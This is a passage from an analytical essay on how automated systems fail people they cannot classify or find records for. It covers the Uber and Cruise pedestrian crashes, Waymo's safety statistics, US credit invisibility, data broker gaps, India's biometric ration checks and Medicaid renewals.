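Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. A few of her earlier positions together would have shown this, but the software discarded them each time it relabelled her. When it kept a label for a moment, it assigned her the usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the road with the traffic.

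Labeling Herzberg correctly as a pedestrian might not have been enough, because the software assigned the goal of crossing only to pedestrians near a crosswalk. It could still project other pedestrians' paths from their speed, but only if it kept the label "pedestrian" without interruption. The NTSB says the software failed to label Herzberg correctly because its design did not account for jaywalkers. Yet Uber's test drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

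The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, which the company called action suppression. The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the human operator time to take over, although no alarm sounded to prompt the operator. Uber introduced the delay because it was worried that the car would brake hard for false alarms.

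The pause used up most of the remaining road. At 43 mph (19.3 metres per second) the car had about 22 metres left, and it covered 19 of them during that second. Police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that surface, or about 9 m/s². At that rate its stopping distance was

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 9} \approx 21 \text{ metres}$$

Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit Herzberg, but slowly. Instead, it hit her at 39 mph. By the end of the pause a collision was unavoidable, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

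Removing the pause alone would have helped very little. Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum of 7 m/s². Under those limits, a car that started braking immediately would still have been going about 35 mph when it reached her.

The Volvo that Uber converted had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

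The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked up about one second before impact. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or at least slow down. The NTSB also blamed Uber for doing little to prevent the inattention that sets in when people supervise a machine that usually works. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

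Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and to brake without the pause. In Uber's simulation, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

### San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman began crossing a four-lane street in San Francisco against the signal. She walked in front of an empty robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

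Cruise commissioned two investigations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent looked for the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed Quinn Emanuel's report with the California Public Utilities Commission. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman (2024) combined the two investigations' timelines into one.

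At first the software recognised the woman correctly. It predicted that she would clear the lane in time, and the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in front of it. Koopman points out that California's traffic code requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. She was in plain view when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Within a second the software lost track of her, and then labelled her as a pedestrian only on and off.

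A pedestrian entered a robotaxi's lane about 21 feet ahead of the car, 0.78 seconds before impact. According to Exponent's analysis, braking at that instant would have avoided the collision. Instead, the car sped up slightly, and its software sent the brake command only a quarter of a second before impact. The software was responding to an unlabelled patch of occupied space, which it treated as a possible vulnerable road user, rather than to a tracked pedestrian.

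Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's conclusion that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. Koopman disagrees because, 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. The software wasn't designed to consider collisions between other road users. Koopman has the better argument. Nobody could have predicted where she would land, but a driver doesn't need to predict that to slow down for a person stranded in the next lane.

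The dragging was more clearly avoidable. The robotaxi stopped 1.8 seconds after impact and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later. Its collision software had wrongly registered a side impact, partly because the vehicle's body blocked the lidar's view of the woman. The car pulled over because of this error, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

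Engineers call the aim of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. Koopman explains that the name is misleading because the industry standard defines the condition only as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Pulling over makes sense for a car with a dented door that is blocking a lane, but only if nobody is under the car or against it, and Cruise's software did not check. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not label or track them.

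Cruise had programmed the manoeuvre to continue for up to 100 feet. Dan Luu, who writes about software engineering, says in his notes on the Quinn Emanuel report that it ended early because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the software misclassified the resulting difference in wheel speeds as a failed wheel-speed sensor.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. Koopman's follow-up paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), argues that the dragging would not have happened if the car had waited for the staff to confirm that it could move. Koopman suspects that Cruise was reluctant to let its cars wait because stalled robotaxis had blocked traffic that summer and drawn heavy criticism.

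Cruise then repeated the mistake in its own account of the crash. Staff received a 14-second video within minutes, but it ended before the car pulled over. Cruise's incident team classed the crash as minor, and its press office drafted a statement that the car had stopped completely after the impact. However, one remote operator had seen the woman on the bonnet and heard the bumps, and a contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood. The first company-wide message about the dragging came at 3:45 the next morning, from an engineer who had gone through the remote team's data. By the time Cruise met its regulators later that day, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but in most of those meetings nobody mentioned it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

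### Cruise and children

The news site The Intercept also obtained internal Cruise documents about children. According to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*, The Intercept reported that Cruise knew its cars had trouble detecting children and kept the cars on the road anyway. Cruise denied that its cars failed to detect children.

In the most specific incident in the summary, the software reportedly recognised a child-sized dummy during a test drive, but the car still hit it at 28 mph. If that is right, Cruise could truthfully have said that its cars detected children, even though detection alone would not have made the children safer. But one test isn't enough to establish how often this happened, and the documents are public only through journalists' accounts, so we can't tell from them whether Cruise's cars were worse around children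 than human drivers are.

Official figures could not settle the matter either. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Cruise and pedestrians, its initial report gave the number of relevant incidents as unknown. According to emails from the San Francisco mayor's office obtained by 404 Media, this was largely because the public had no easy way to report dangerous driving by autonomous vehicles. Injury counts also leave out near misses, such as one in a bystander's video that showed a Cruise car accelerating into a crosswalk while two women and two children were slowly crossing.

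### Braking for an object without a label

In Tempe, the car failed to yield because its software kept reclassifying Herzberg. Category-free obstacle avoidance doesn't require classification, because it uses only the position, size and movement of whatever the sensors detect. One common design divides the surroundings into small cells, marks each cell as occupied or free, estimates how the occupied ones are moving, and keeps the car out of any cell that is occupied or soon will be. It treats a woman with a bicycle, a wheelchair user and a fallen mattress all as obstacles to avoid.

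The Tempe crash is the best argument for this approach. When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was travelling at 44 mph. Gentle braking at 3 m/s², less than half of Uber's limit, would have stopped it in about 65 metres, and it had 107 metres available. The software could have measured her movement for well over a second and still stopped well short of her, without deciding what she was. Uber's simulation of its improved software is weaker evidence than it looks. That version also labelled her correctly, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping her history would have achieved by itself.

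In San Francisco, the only protective response that worked before the impact was braking for space the car detected as occupied but had not labelled. The car braked far too late to avoid the woman, and this response could not have helped once she was beneath the car, where the sensors barely reached.

Labels are still useful because they help predict what an object may do next. A child and a post at the kerb can be the same size and equally still, but only the child may run into the road. A car that ignored labels would have to crawl past every post or pass every child at full speed. The sensible design is for the car to yield to anything solid in its path and use labels to slow down earlier for people.

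The main drawback of avoiding obstacles without classifying them is false stops. Steam, spray, a plastic bag or a low branch can look like an obstacle, and a car that brakes hard for a bag may be hit from behind. Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents involving its self-driving test cars in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed a sudden stop, so the figures show only that rear-end crashes were the most common kind.

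How sure should the software be before it brakes? Let $p$ be the probability that the object is a person, $H$ the harm of hitting a person, and $C$ the cost of a false stop. Braking is the better choice when $pH > (1-p)C$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C}{C + H}$$

If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as a false stop, the car should brake whenever the chance that the object is a person exceeds about 0.1%. A rule that brakes only after a confident label requires a much higher probability. The same reasoning favours acting early, since easing off the accelerator is much less disruptive than an emergency stop and so is justified by even weaker evidence. Uber's design missed the chance for gentler responses, and by the time it predicted a collision only hard braking was left.

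After the Tempe crash, Uber removed the pause and let braking build up four times as fast, and it reported no increase in hard stops for false alarms. That result is encouraging but weak evidence, because the cars were by then driving a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, instead of up to 45 mph, and slower cars have fewer emergencies, real or false.

The same reasoning applies to the common claim that self-driving cars mistake wheelchairs for bicycles, which is best treated as an untested hypothesis about cars now in service. It is plausible because wheelchairs have large spoked wheels, and Uber's software labelled Herzberg as a bicycle when she was walking beside one. The mistake could be serious, because that software expected bicycles to travel along the lane, and a wheelchair user on a crossing moves across it. But Herzberg was not using a wheelchair, and the detectors in the Montreal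 car-park study described earlier could choose only among categories of pedestrian, so they could not have labelled a wheelchair as a bicycle. Testing the claim would mean recording both the label and the predicted path as wheelchair users cross in front of a car, because a wrong label does little harm if the software still predicts the right path.

### Robotaxi injury figures for pedestrians

Uber's test car and Cruise's robotaxi are not representative of the robotaxis on the road in 2026. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas and had been in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian. It estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas, so its cars had 93% fewer. An earlier Waymo paper, accepted by the journal Traffic Injury Prevention,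 found a 92% reduction over 56.7 million miles, so the advantage has held as the fleet has grown.

The company selects and analyses these figures itself, but it can't easily hide crashes because federal rules require it to report any crash with an alleged injury. It also publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The count includes crashes that were the pedestrian's fault.

The reduction is also too large for chance or unreported crashes to explain. With a count as small as seven, chance could put the true figure anywhere from about 3 to 14, but even 14 would be an 85% reduction. Waymo raises the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human figure falls to about 63, and the reduction is still 89%. Separate data from insurance claims also show a large reduction. In a study led by the reinsurer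 Swiss Re with Waymo, bodily injury claims over 25 million miles were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars.

The human drivers in the comparison include drunk, speeding and distracted ones. The average driver is the right comparison for judging whether robotaxis protect pedestrians overall, because pedestrians share the road with all of these drivers. Some critics would prefer to compare robotaxis with a sober, attentive driver, and the advantage would then be smaller.

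Other limits matter more. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The figures for human drivers are not adjusted for time of day. Waymo also counts only crashes in which something touched its car, so a pedestrian who jumps out of the way and breaks a wrist would not be in the comparison.

Waymo's figures also bear on the harm caused by false stops. Its vehicles had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected of human drivers. That is its smallest advantage for any type of injury crash, and these collisions make up nearly half of its injury crashes. The data do not show how many followed a needless stop. Still, Waymo's vehicles rarely injure pedestrians, and the lower total shows that protecting pedestrians has not required an overall increase in rear-end injuries.

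### Children and wheelchair users within the average

The 93% reduction is an average over everyone on foot. Waymo breaks its crashes down by city, severity and type of collision, but not by the victim's age or disability. That breakdown would be useful because the miss rates in the previous section were much higher for children than for adults.

The published total could be the same even if Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers for some group of pedestrians. If the group accounted for one in twenty of the pedestrian injuries that human drivers would have caused, that would be between four and five of the 93. Four or five of the seven crashes would then involve the group, and everybody else would have two or three instead of 88, with the average reduction still at 93%.

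A breakdown would help with a group of that size but not a much smaller one. If wheelchair users made up one in a hundred of the expected injuries, human drivers would have injured about one over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous to wheelchair users as human drivers would then have a 39% chance of injuring none, and a fleet twice as dangerous would have a 16% chance. Waymo would need to drive nearly 900 million miles without injuring any wheelchair users before anyone could say, with the usual 95% confidence, that its cars were safer for them than human drivers.

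By its own count, Cruise had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian before October 2023. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, about one pedestrian injury every three million miles, an average driver would have an 18% chance of doing the same. The record was therefore weak evidence of how safe the cars were even around pedestrians in general, and it contained no information about what the cars would do with a person underneath them.

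There is also no good human-driver baseline for children or wheelchair users. Comparing injury rates for children would require knowing how often human-driven cars and robotaxis each encounter them, and public mileage data do not record who was on the pavement. For wheelchair users, even the number of injuries is uncertain because police reports often omit the wheelchair.

Waymo has far more detailed records than any police force, because its cars record their surroundings on every trip. It could publish how early its cars slow down for children and wheelchair users and how closely they pass them, which would provide thousands of observations for every crash. But if Waymo used its software to identify these encounters, the data would leave out any child or wheelchair user the software had labelled as something else.

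## People without usable records

Lenders, benefits offices and health insurers usually make decisions about people they never see. Their software relies on records, and it may lack a usable one for three reasons. The person may have no record, like an adult who has never borrowed. The record may be too thin to score, for example if it shows only a credit card opened last month. Or the software may fail to match the person to a good record because a clerk misspelled a name or the person moved house.

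A missing record, a thin record and an unmatched record can all lead to the same refusal, so the applicant may not know which one caused it, but each needs a different fix. Someone with no record needs another way to prove who they are or what they earn. Someone with a thin record may need only time, or other evidence such as rent payments. An unmatched record needs better matching, and collecting more data about the person could make the problem worse by creating more records to match.

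### Americans without a credit score

The best national figures come from American credit files. Credit bureaus collect lenders' reports of loans and repayments, and a scoring model turns each person's file into a number. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, estimated that 25.9 million adults were "credit invisible" at the end of 2010, meaning they had no file. In June 2025 it cut that estimate to 13.5 million and put the figure for 2020 at 7.0 million.

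The CFPB cannot directly count adults who have no credit record, whom it calls "credit invisible", so it subtracts the number of people with a record from the Census Bureau's number of adults. It estimates the number with a record from an anonymous sample of one credit bureau's files. If the sample excludes a type of file, people who have only that type are wrongly counted as credit invisible. Kambara (2025) explains in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* that the first sample left out everyone whose file contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts.

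The first count also made a smaller error in the opposite direction by including files that contained only inquiries, the entries created when lenders check an applicant. Removing those files raised the share of adults without a record from 11.0% to 12.0%. Adding the files that the first count had missed then lowered it to 5.8%.

| Share of US adults | 2010, first estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
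|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| Record with too little information to score | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Record too old to score | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Scored record | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The correction matters less to borrowers than the halving of the headline figure suggests. Most of the people it moved out of the first row went into the second and third, where they still had no score, so a lender that requires one would still have turned them away. The correction lowered the estimated share of adults without a score in 2010 from 19.3% to 18.4%. The share fell more over the following decade, reaching 12.5% in 2020. That was about 32 million people, of whom 7.0 million had no record and 25.3 million had an unscored one.

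American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was* reports that the unscored group grew over the decade, but it swaps the old and corrected figures for 2010. On the corrected figures, the group shrank from 29.7 million to 25.3 million. In the article, Kelvin Chen of the Consumer Bankers Association suggested that credit invisibility might now be rare enough to treat case by case, but Jennifer Tescher of the Financial Health Network, a non-profit, said the unscored group had become more important. Tescher's view fits the figures better, since the unscored outnumber the invisible by more than three to one.

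Even the corrected count involves some guesswork. Credit bureaus hold "fragment files", pieces of a person's history that they have not matched to the main file. Each fragment the CFPB counted as a separate person would lower its estimate of people without records by one. The CFPB therefore discards any record that disappears within the next four years, because it may have been a fragment. Tucker notes that the 2020 census undercounted Black Americans by 3.3% and renters by 1.5%. A person missing from both the census and the credit files is not counted, which would make the 7.0 million figure too low.

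### Missing input at the moment of decision

Tucker's 2025 proposal defines algorithmic exclusion as failure or harm arising from insufficient input data. It focuses on the moment of decision, when a finished model lacks facts it needs about a particular person. Kendra Albert and Maggie Delano had used the same phrase as the title of a 2022 paper.

Tucker's 2023 paper explains the difference from bias with a standard equation:

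$$Y = X\beta + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is what the model predicts, such as whether an applicant will repay, and $X$ is the applicant's own data. The weights $\beta$ come from other people's data, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. Most fairness research concerns $\beta$. For example, a hiring model may give too much weight to a four-year degree because past recruits with degrees had other advantages. Exclusion is a problem with $X$, because even a model with perfectly fair weights can't score somebody whose $X$ is blank.

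Publishing an algorithm doesn't reveal whether an applicant's data are missing, because the code is the same either way. Auditors generally look for bias in $\beta$ rather than for missing data. Tucker examined a published audit framework and found that only one of its twelve components concerned input data. That component covered whether the data were representative, not whether they were present.

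Imputation helps only if something about the person is on file. If a person's income $x_1$ is missing but their rent $x_2$ is on file, the analyst can estimate their income from people who pay similar rent, $E[x_1 \mid x_2]$. If nothing is on file, the only estimate left is $E[x_1]$, the average over everybody who does have a record. Everyone without a record then gets the same score, so the lender can't use it to tell them apart. The average is also likely to be wrong for the group, because people with full records tend to be better off. Tucker's research with data companies, some owned by or close to credit bureaus, found that in practice missing data usually led to no prediction rather than a sophisticated estimate.

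Records can go unmatched when companies build a person's profile from many sources, because they need a "key" to join them. A supermarket loyalty number is a good key. Names, addresses, emails and phone numbers are less reliable, especially for people with unstable lives. Poor American families move often, sometimes into shelters or short-term housing. Phone companies reassign almost 35 million numbers a year, so one person's history can end up attached to somebody else. Researchers who studied mortgage lending reported at conferences that Black borrowers' loan records had more misspellings and missing addresses, which made them harder to match. Tucker treats this as anecdotal but plausible.

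One of the 2023 paper's examples fits the concept only loosely. Tucker and a colleague bought Google adverts on searches for 865 combinations of first and last names. The advertising software shows a new advert often until it has enough responses to assess it. Searches for distinctively Black names are rarer, so the software takes longer to collect those responses and shows unwanted adverts, such as ones offering criminal-record checks, for longer. This harm does result from sparse data, but the software still produced an output, so an ordinary audit of outputs could find the harm.

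### Income and consumer profiles

For *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (2024), Neumann, Tucker and colleagues ran five field tests with 15 data brokers, which compile and sell consumer profiles. People with higher incomes or in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile, and their profiles were more likely to be accurate. The researchers link this to the time people spend online and the number of devices they own. Differences between brokers explained virtually none of the variation in accuracy, although they did affect who had a profile. Switching brokers might therefore change whom a company reaches, but the company should not expect more accurate profiles of poor people.

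Older tests suggest that the profiles can be patchy. In an experiment described in Tucker's 2023 paper, 14 brokers tried to profile the web browsers of about 35,000 survey panel members. Each broker made between 346 and 14,342 predictions of gender, and twelve made fewer than 2,500. Slides by Neumann and Tucker also list predictions of age, and the broker with 2,336 predictions for gender had 33,036 for age. A missing prediction therefore sometimes meant that the broker lacked one fact, not that it had no record of the person.

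Eleven of the 14 brokers predicted gender correctly less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Someone with no profile at such a broker has lost little, at least until a company uses such profiles for something important.

Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński (2022), in *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, had better ground truth because North Carolina's public voter register gave each person's age. They selected 35,720 voters from the register, with equal numbers of Hispanic, Asian, Black and white voters and the same mix of ages in each group. They then sent the names and addresses to the broker Experian and paid it to return each person's age.

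Experian failed to match 27% of the Hispanic voters, 22% of the Asian voters, 21% of the Black voters and 18% of the white voters. Some of the records it did match gave the wrong age, so it returned a match with the right age for 51% of Hispanic voters and 64% of white voters. Within every group, coverage was also lower in poorer areas, and the ethnic gaps persisted after the researchers adjusted for poverty, age and gender.

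The test used a marketing service that Experian closed in April 2021. Experian's products for credit or identity checks, which the researchers could not access, may do better. But everyone in the sample had registered to vote, so the gaps among all adults are probably larger. The gaps can also affect people outside advertising. Kaplan and colleagues cite reports that some people could not get a Covid vaccine because the booking process relied on Experian to confirm their identity.

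### Auditing who is absent

Tucker's modest 2025 proposal would add exclusion to the "bias, discrimination, and other harms" from algorithms listed in American bills, and would make a similar change to the EU's AI Act. Agencies would have to run "representation audits" to identify people who may lack the data a model needs. Burnham, in *How algorithmic data deserts exclude consumers*, describes this as comparing the population a system is meant to serve with the people who appear in its data and outputs. Lenders would also tell rejected applicants which data were missing, such as a housing history.

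The proposal doesn't require anyone to collect more data, and it expressly makes no recommendation about what to do once an audit finds a gap. Burnham credits Tucker with ideas about data portability, but the proposal doesn't contain any. It exempts people who chose to leave no data, and it applies only where a prediction would benefit the person. The exemption is right in principle but hard to apply, because records rarely show why a field is blank.

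Tucker argues that the audits would be cheap because a missing input is easy to detect, more so than subtle discrimination in a model's outputs. That is true when an applicant fills in a form and turns out to have no credit history, but not when someone never applies or was left off a mailing list. Finding those people takes a count from outside the system, as in the CFPB's subtraction, and the CFPB's first attempt was wrong by more than 12 million people.

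Another objection is that if regulators penalise missing predictions, lenders would avoid the penalty by guessing, giving everyone a score however bad it is. Tucker answers that a bad score at least leaves something to examine, whereas under present rules a firm can escape an audit by producing no score. That is a good answer for auditors, but an applicant refused based on a guess is no better off until somebody acts on the audit.

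### Fingerprints at the ration shop

A family can lose its food when a welfare system fails to match a record. India's Public Distribution System sells grain to poor households through local ration shops at 10% to 20% of the market price. The government has given more than 1.2 billion people an Aadhaar number, an identity number linked to their fingerprints and other biometric data.

In 2016 the Indian state of Jharkhand began requiring ration-card holders to confirm their identity through Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. Someone in each household had to obtain an Aadhaar number, get officials to link it to the household's ration card, and press a finger on a scanner in the shop at every purchase. A person whose fingerprint failed three times could ask for a one-time password by text message, but shopkeepers had no effective way to override the machine.

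Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar persuaded the state to introduce the scanners in random order for their study, *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020). Of 132 sub-districts, 87 got the scanners early and 45 got them late. The researchers surveyed 3,840 households chosen to represent 15.1 million people.

The scanners changed little on average, but the share of households that received nothing in a given month rose by 2.4 percentage points, equivalent to nearly 300,000 people. That estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The harm fell on the 23% of households whose cards had no linked Aadhaar number at the outset. Their chance of receiving nothing rose by 10 percentage points, enough to account for almost the whole increase (10% of 23% is 2.3%). These households had valid ration cards, and they were poorer and less educated than the rest. Shops with poor phone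 signal did no worse than others, so unreliable connections were not the main problem.

For people who did get their grain, the time and travel cost of collecting it rose by 17%, partly because wasted trips to the shop doubled.

A second reform in July 2017 did more damage. Until then the state had sent each shop enough grain for every household on its list, whatever the shop had sold. Now it used the scanners' records to work out how much grain each shop should still have, and subtracted that amount from what it sent. Many shopkeepers had already sold that grain on the open market or let it spoil. They passed part of the shortfall on to their customers, and an estimated 1.7 million more people received nothing that month. The reform was so unpopular that the state suspended it after four months.

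The study's best-known result is that 1.5 to 2 million people lost benefits at some point. The fingerprint check shut out only about 300,000 of them, while the other 1.2 to 1.7 million lost benefits because supplies were cut. Some customers also received less grain than they gave a fingerprint for. The state's records would show those sales as complete, with biometric proof that the right person had been there.

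### The case for strict checks

Jharkhand had good reason to want better records. Nationally, an estimated 42% of the subsidised grain never reached the people it was meant for in 2011–12, and the programme costs about 1% of India's GDP. Much of the missing grain was stolen from the poor, so a check that stopped the theft would also help the people it inconvenienced.

The second reform did cut theft. When the state began adjusting shipments, the value of grain it sent out fell sharply. In the first month, most of that drop came from less grain going missing between the warehouse and the customer. There was no such drop for sugar, salt and kerosene, which the new rule did not cover. Shopkeepers who had received scanners early expected the bribe for a shop licence to fall by 72%, so they plainly thought the business would soon become less lucrative.

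Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, object that a reform lasting four months doesn't overturn their diagnosis of "pain without gain". Muralidharan and colleagues agree in their reply that the scanners alone brought no gain, but they defend the result for the second reform. The evidence supports their claim that theft fell while that reform lasted. Over the four months, though, only 51% of the money saved came from reduced theft, and the other 49% came from people losing benefits they had been receiving. That is a poor trade-off, even leaving aside whether it would have continued.

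Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that if the state had let every shop start from zero instead of demanding months of old stock, theft would still have fallen by 13.4% of the value of grain sent out, with no loss to recipients on average. They had earlier studied biometric cards for wages and pensions in Andhra Pradesh, where the state introduced the cards over several years and let officials override failed matches freely. Theft fell there too, and recipients were better off. The two states differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the override contributed, but Andhra Pradesh does show that a government can control fraud without excluding large numbers of people.

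A government that counts savings without checking on the people it removed can record wrongful cancellations as fraud prevented. Between 2016 and 2018, Jharkhand cancelled ration cards that it said belonged to "ghosts", invented people whose grain somebody else collected. The Wire reports that a sample survey found close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households.

### Face scans for mothers and children

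India has since moved from fingerprints to face recognition. According to Down To Earth's *Mandatory facial recognition for women’s nutrition scheme sparks fears of exclusion*, face recognition became compulsory on 1 July 2025 for pregnant and nursing women who collect take-home food rations. A worker at the local childcare centre uses a phone to photograph the woman, and an app called Poshan Tracker compares the picture with one on file. The government's Press Information Bureau says verification prevents theft and removes fake entries.

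BOOM's *When a face scan decides who eats and who keeps their job* describes a worker trying to get the app to match a woman's face to the photo already on file. The worker told her to keep her face straight, blink, and perhaps pull her scarf over her head as in the earlier photo. Everyone present knew who she was. Scroll reports on families, including a small Birhor community, who have no photo on file because they were never registered. Registration requires documents and a working mobile number for the passcode.

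Deccan Herald's *2.79 crore Anganwadi kids avail benefits of take-home ration scheme* reports that, according to ministry figures for December 2025, 27.9 million of 47.3 million beneficiaries had received rations through the system. The newspaper gives this as 52.68%, but the two numbers work out at 59%, so the ministry was probably using more than one total. By either percentage, more than 40% had not received rations through the system. BOOM's *AI facial recognition is denying food to pregnant women across India* attributes thousands of missed rations to failed scans. The ministry's figures don't show how many people missed rations for this reason, because those with no recorded ration also include people who didn't come, people whose centre had no food, and people who were handed the packet by a worker who didn't use the app.

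Enrolment has improved. I-CONnect's *Automating exclusion* reports that 76.9% of beneficiaries had completed the identity check by August 2025, and The South First's *Poshan Tracker* reports a later figure of nearly 98% and a feature that matches faces offline. The ministry did not say what had happened to the remaining 2%. Both percentages cover only registered people, so neither includes families like those in Scroll's report.

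The Indian government is extending biometric checks. Since 1 October 2026 it has required them for subsidised cooking gas, according to Burt (2026) in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory*, and the Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026) reports that ration shops will also use face recognition. Two weeks later, another ministry took a different approach with a school scholarship, described in The Indian Awaaz's *Govt makes Aadhaar mandatory for Children Scheme of PM CARES* (2026). The scholarship asks for Aadhaar but does not refuse children who have no number or whose authentication fails. Officials check other documents instead.

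### Medicaid renewals

Matching can also spare people paperwork. States must periodically confirm that each member of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, still qualifies. Under federal rules, they must first try to do this with data they can already reach, such as wage records and food-assistance files. If the data confirm that the person qualifies, the state renews the cover without the person having to do anything, which officials call an *ex parte* renewal. If the data are missing or inconclusive, the state sends a form. If the form doesn't come back in time, the state ends the cover for a "procedural" reason, without having found the person ineligible.

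During the pandemic, US states had to keep nearly everyone enrolled in Medicaid, and from April 2023 they could remove people again. The health-policy organisation KFF counted more than 25 million people who had lost cover by September 2024, about 17 million of them (69%) for procedural reasons. The state's log has the same entry for people who ignored the renewal form because they had moved to an employer's insurance and people who still qualified but never saw the form because it went to an old address.

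States have to remove people who no longer qualify. Many pay private insurers a fixed monthly sum for each member, so they keep paying for people who have moved away or found other insurance, even if those people never see a doctor. But an unreturned form is poor evidence that someone has done either.

In 2023 some states failed to use data they already had. Children qualify for Medicaid at higher family incomes than their parents, so a wage record could confirm that a child was eligible without confirming that the parent was. Software in about 30 states treated the household as a unit and sent a form for everyone. If the form wasn't returned, the child lost coverage too. The federal government made the states correct this and announced that nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, would get their coverage back.

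Work requirements will make these records matter more. Under a federal law passed in July 2025, most adults covered by Medicaid's expansion to people slightly above the old income limits must show that they work, study or do community service for 80 hours a month, or earn at least $580 a month. States have until January 2027 to start, unless they obtain an extension. They must again check available data before asking for proof. Someone on a supermarket's payroll should pass without having to do anything. A cleaner who is paid in cash may work the same hours, but no employer reports them, so the cleaner will get a notice and have 30 days to produce proof. A cleaner who misses the notice will lose cover unless the state continues it while it checks.

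The exemption for people in poor health has a similar weakness. States can look for evidence of poor health in medical claims, but those exist only for people who have seen a doctor.

Arkansas introduced a work requirement for Medicaid in 2018, and about 18,000 people lost coverage within months, before a court stopped it. Surveys led by the health economist Benjamin Sommers found that more than 95% of the people subject to the rule already met it or should have been exempt. The difficulty was getting that into the state's records.

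## Whether refusing to share data may count against a person

A driver who turns down an insurer's discount for fitting a monitor in the car is choosing to withhold data, unlike a cleaner who works for cash and has no payroll record to show. Economists have a well-known argument that the insurer should assume the worst about that driver. The argument depends on conditions that often fail, and even where they hold, it doesn't follow that the insurer should be allowed to act on the assumption.

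### Why silence can look like bad news

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who knows facts about a product that the buyer doesn't. The salesman can conceal any of these facts but can't lie about them. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium, when each side is responding as well as it can to the other, the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the buyer. The buyer assumes the worst about any withheld fact, so hiding it never helps. Economists call this process unravelling. Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument in a paper on warranties the same year.

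Suppose five drivers cost an insurer $200, $400, $600, $800 and $1,000 a year in claims. The drivers know how they drive, but the insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges each of them the average, $600. It then offers them monitors. Drivers who install one pay their own cost, and the rest pay the average cost of those still without one.

| Round | Costs of the silent drivers | Price of silence | Who then shares |
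|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200, $400, $600, $800, $1,000 | $600 | The $200 and $400 drivers |
| 2 | $600, $800, $1,000 | $800 | The $600 driver |
| 3 | $800, $1,000 | $900 | The $800 driver |
| 4 | $1,000 | $1,000 | Nobody |

A driver with cost $c$ shares data whenever $c < E[c \mid \text{silent}]$, the average cost of the drivers who don't share. Each good driver who starts sharing raises that average for the rest. The last driver never shares, but the insurer knows that driver's cost anyway. The $800 driver paid $600 before the offer and now pays $800 with a monitor in the car, although fitting it was nominally voluntary.

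### When the inference breaks down

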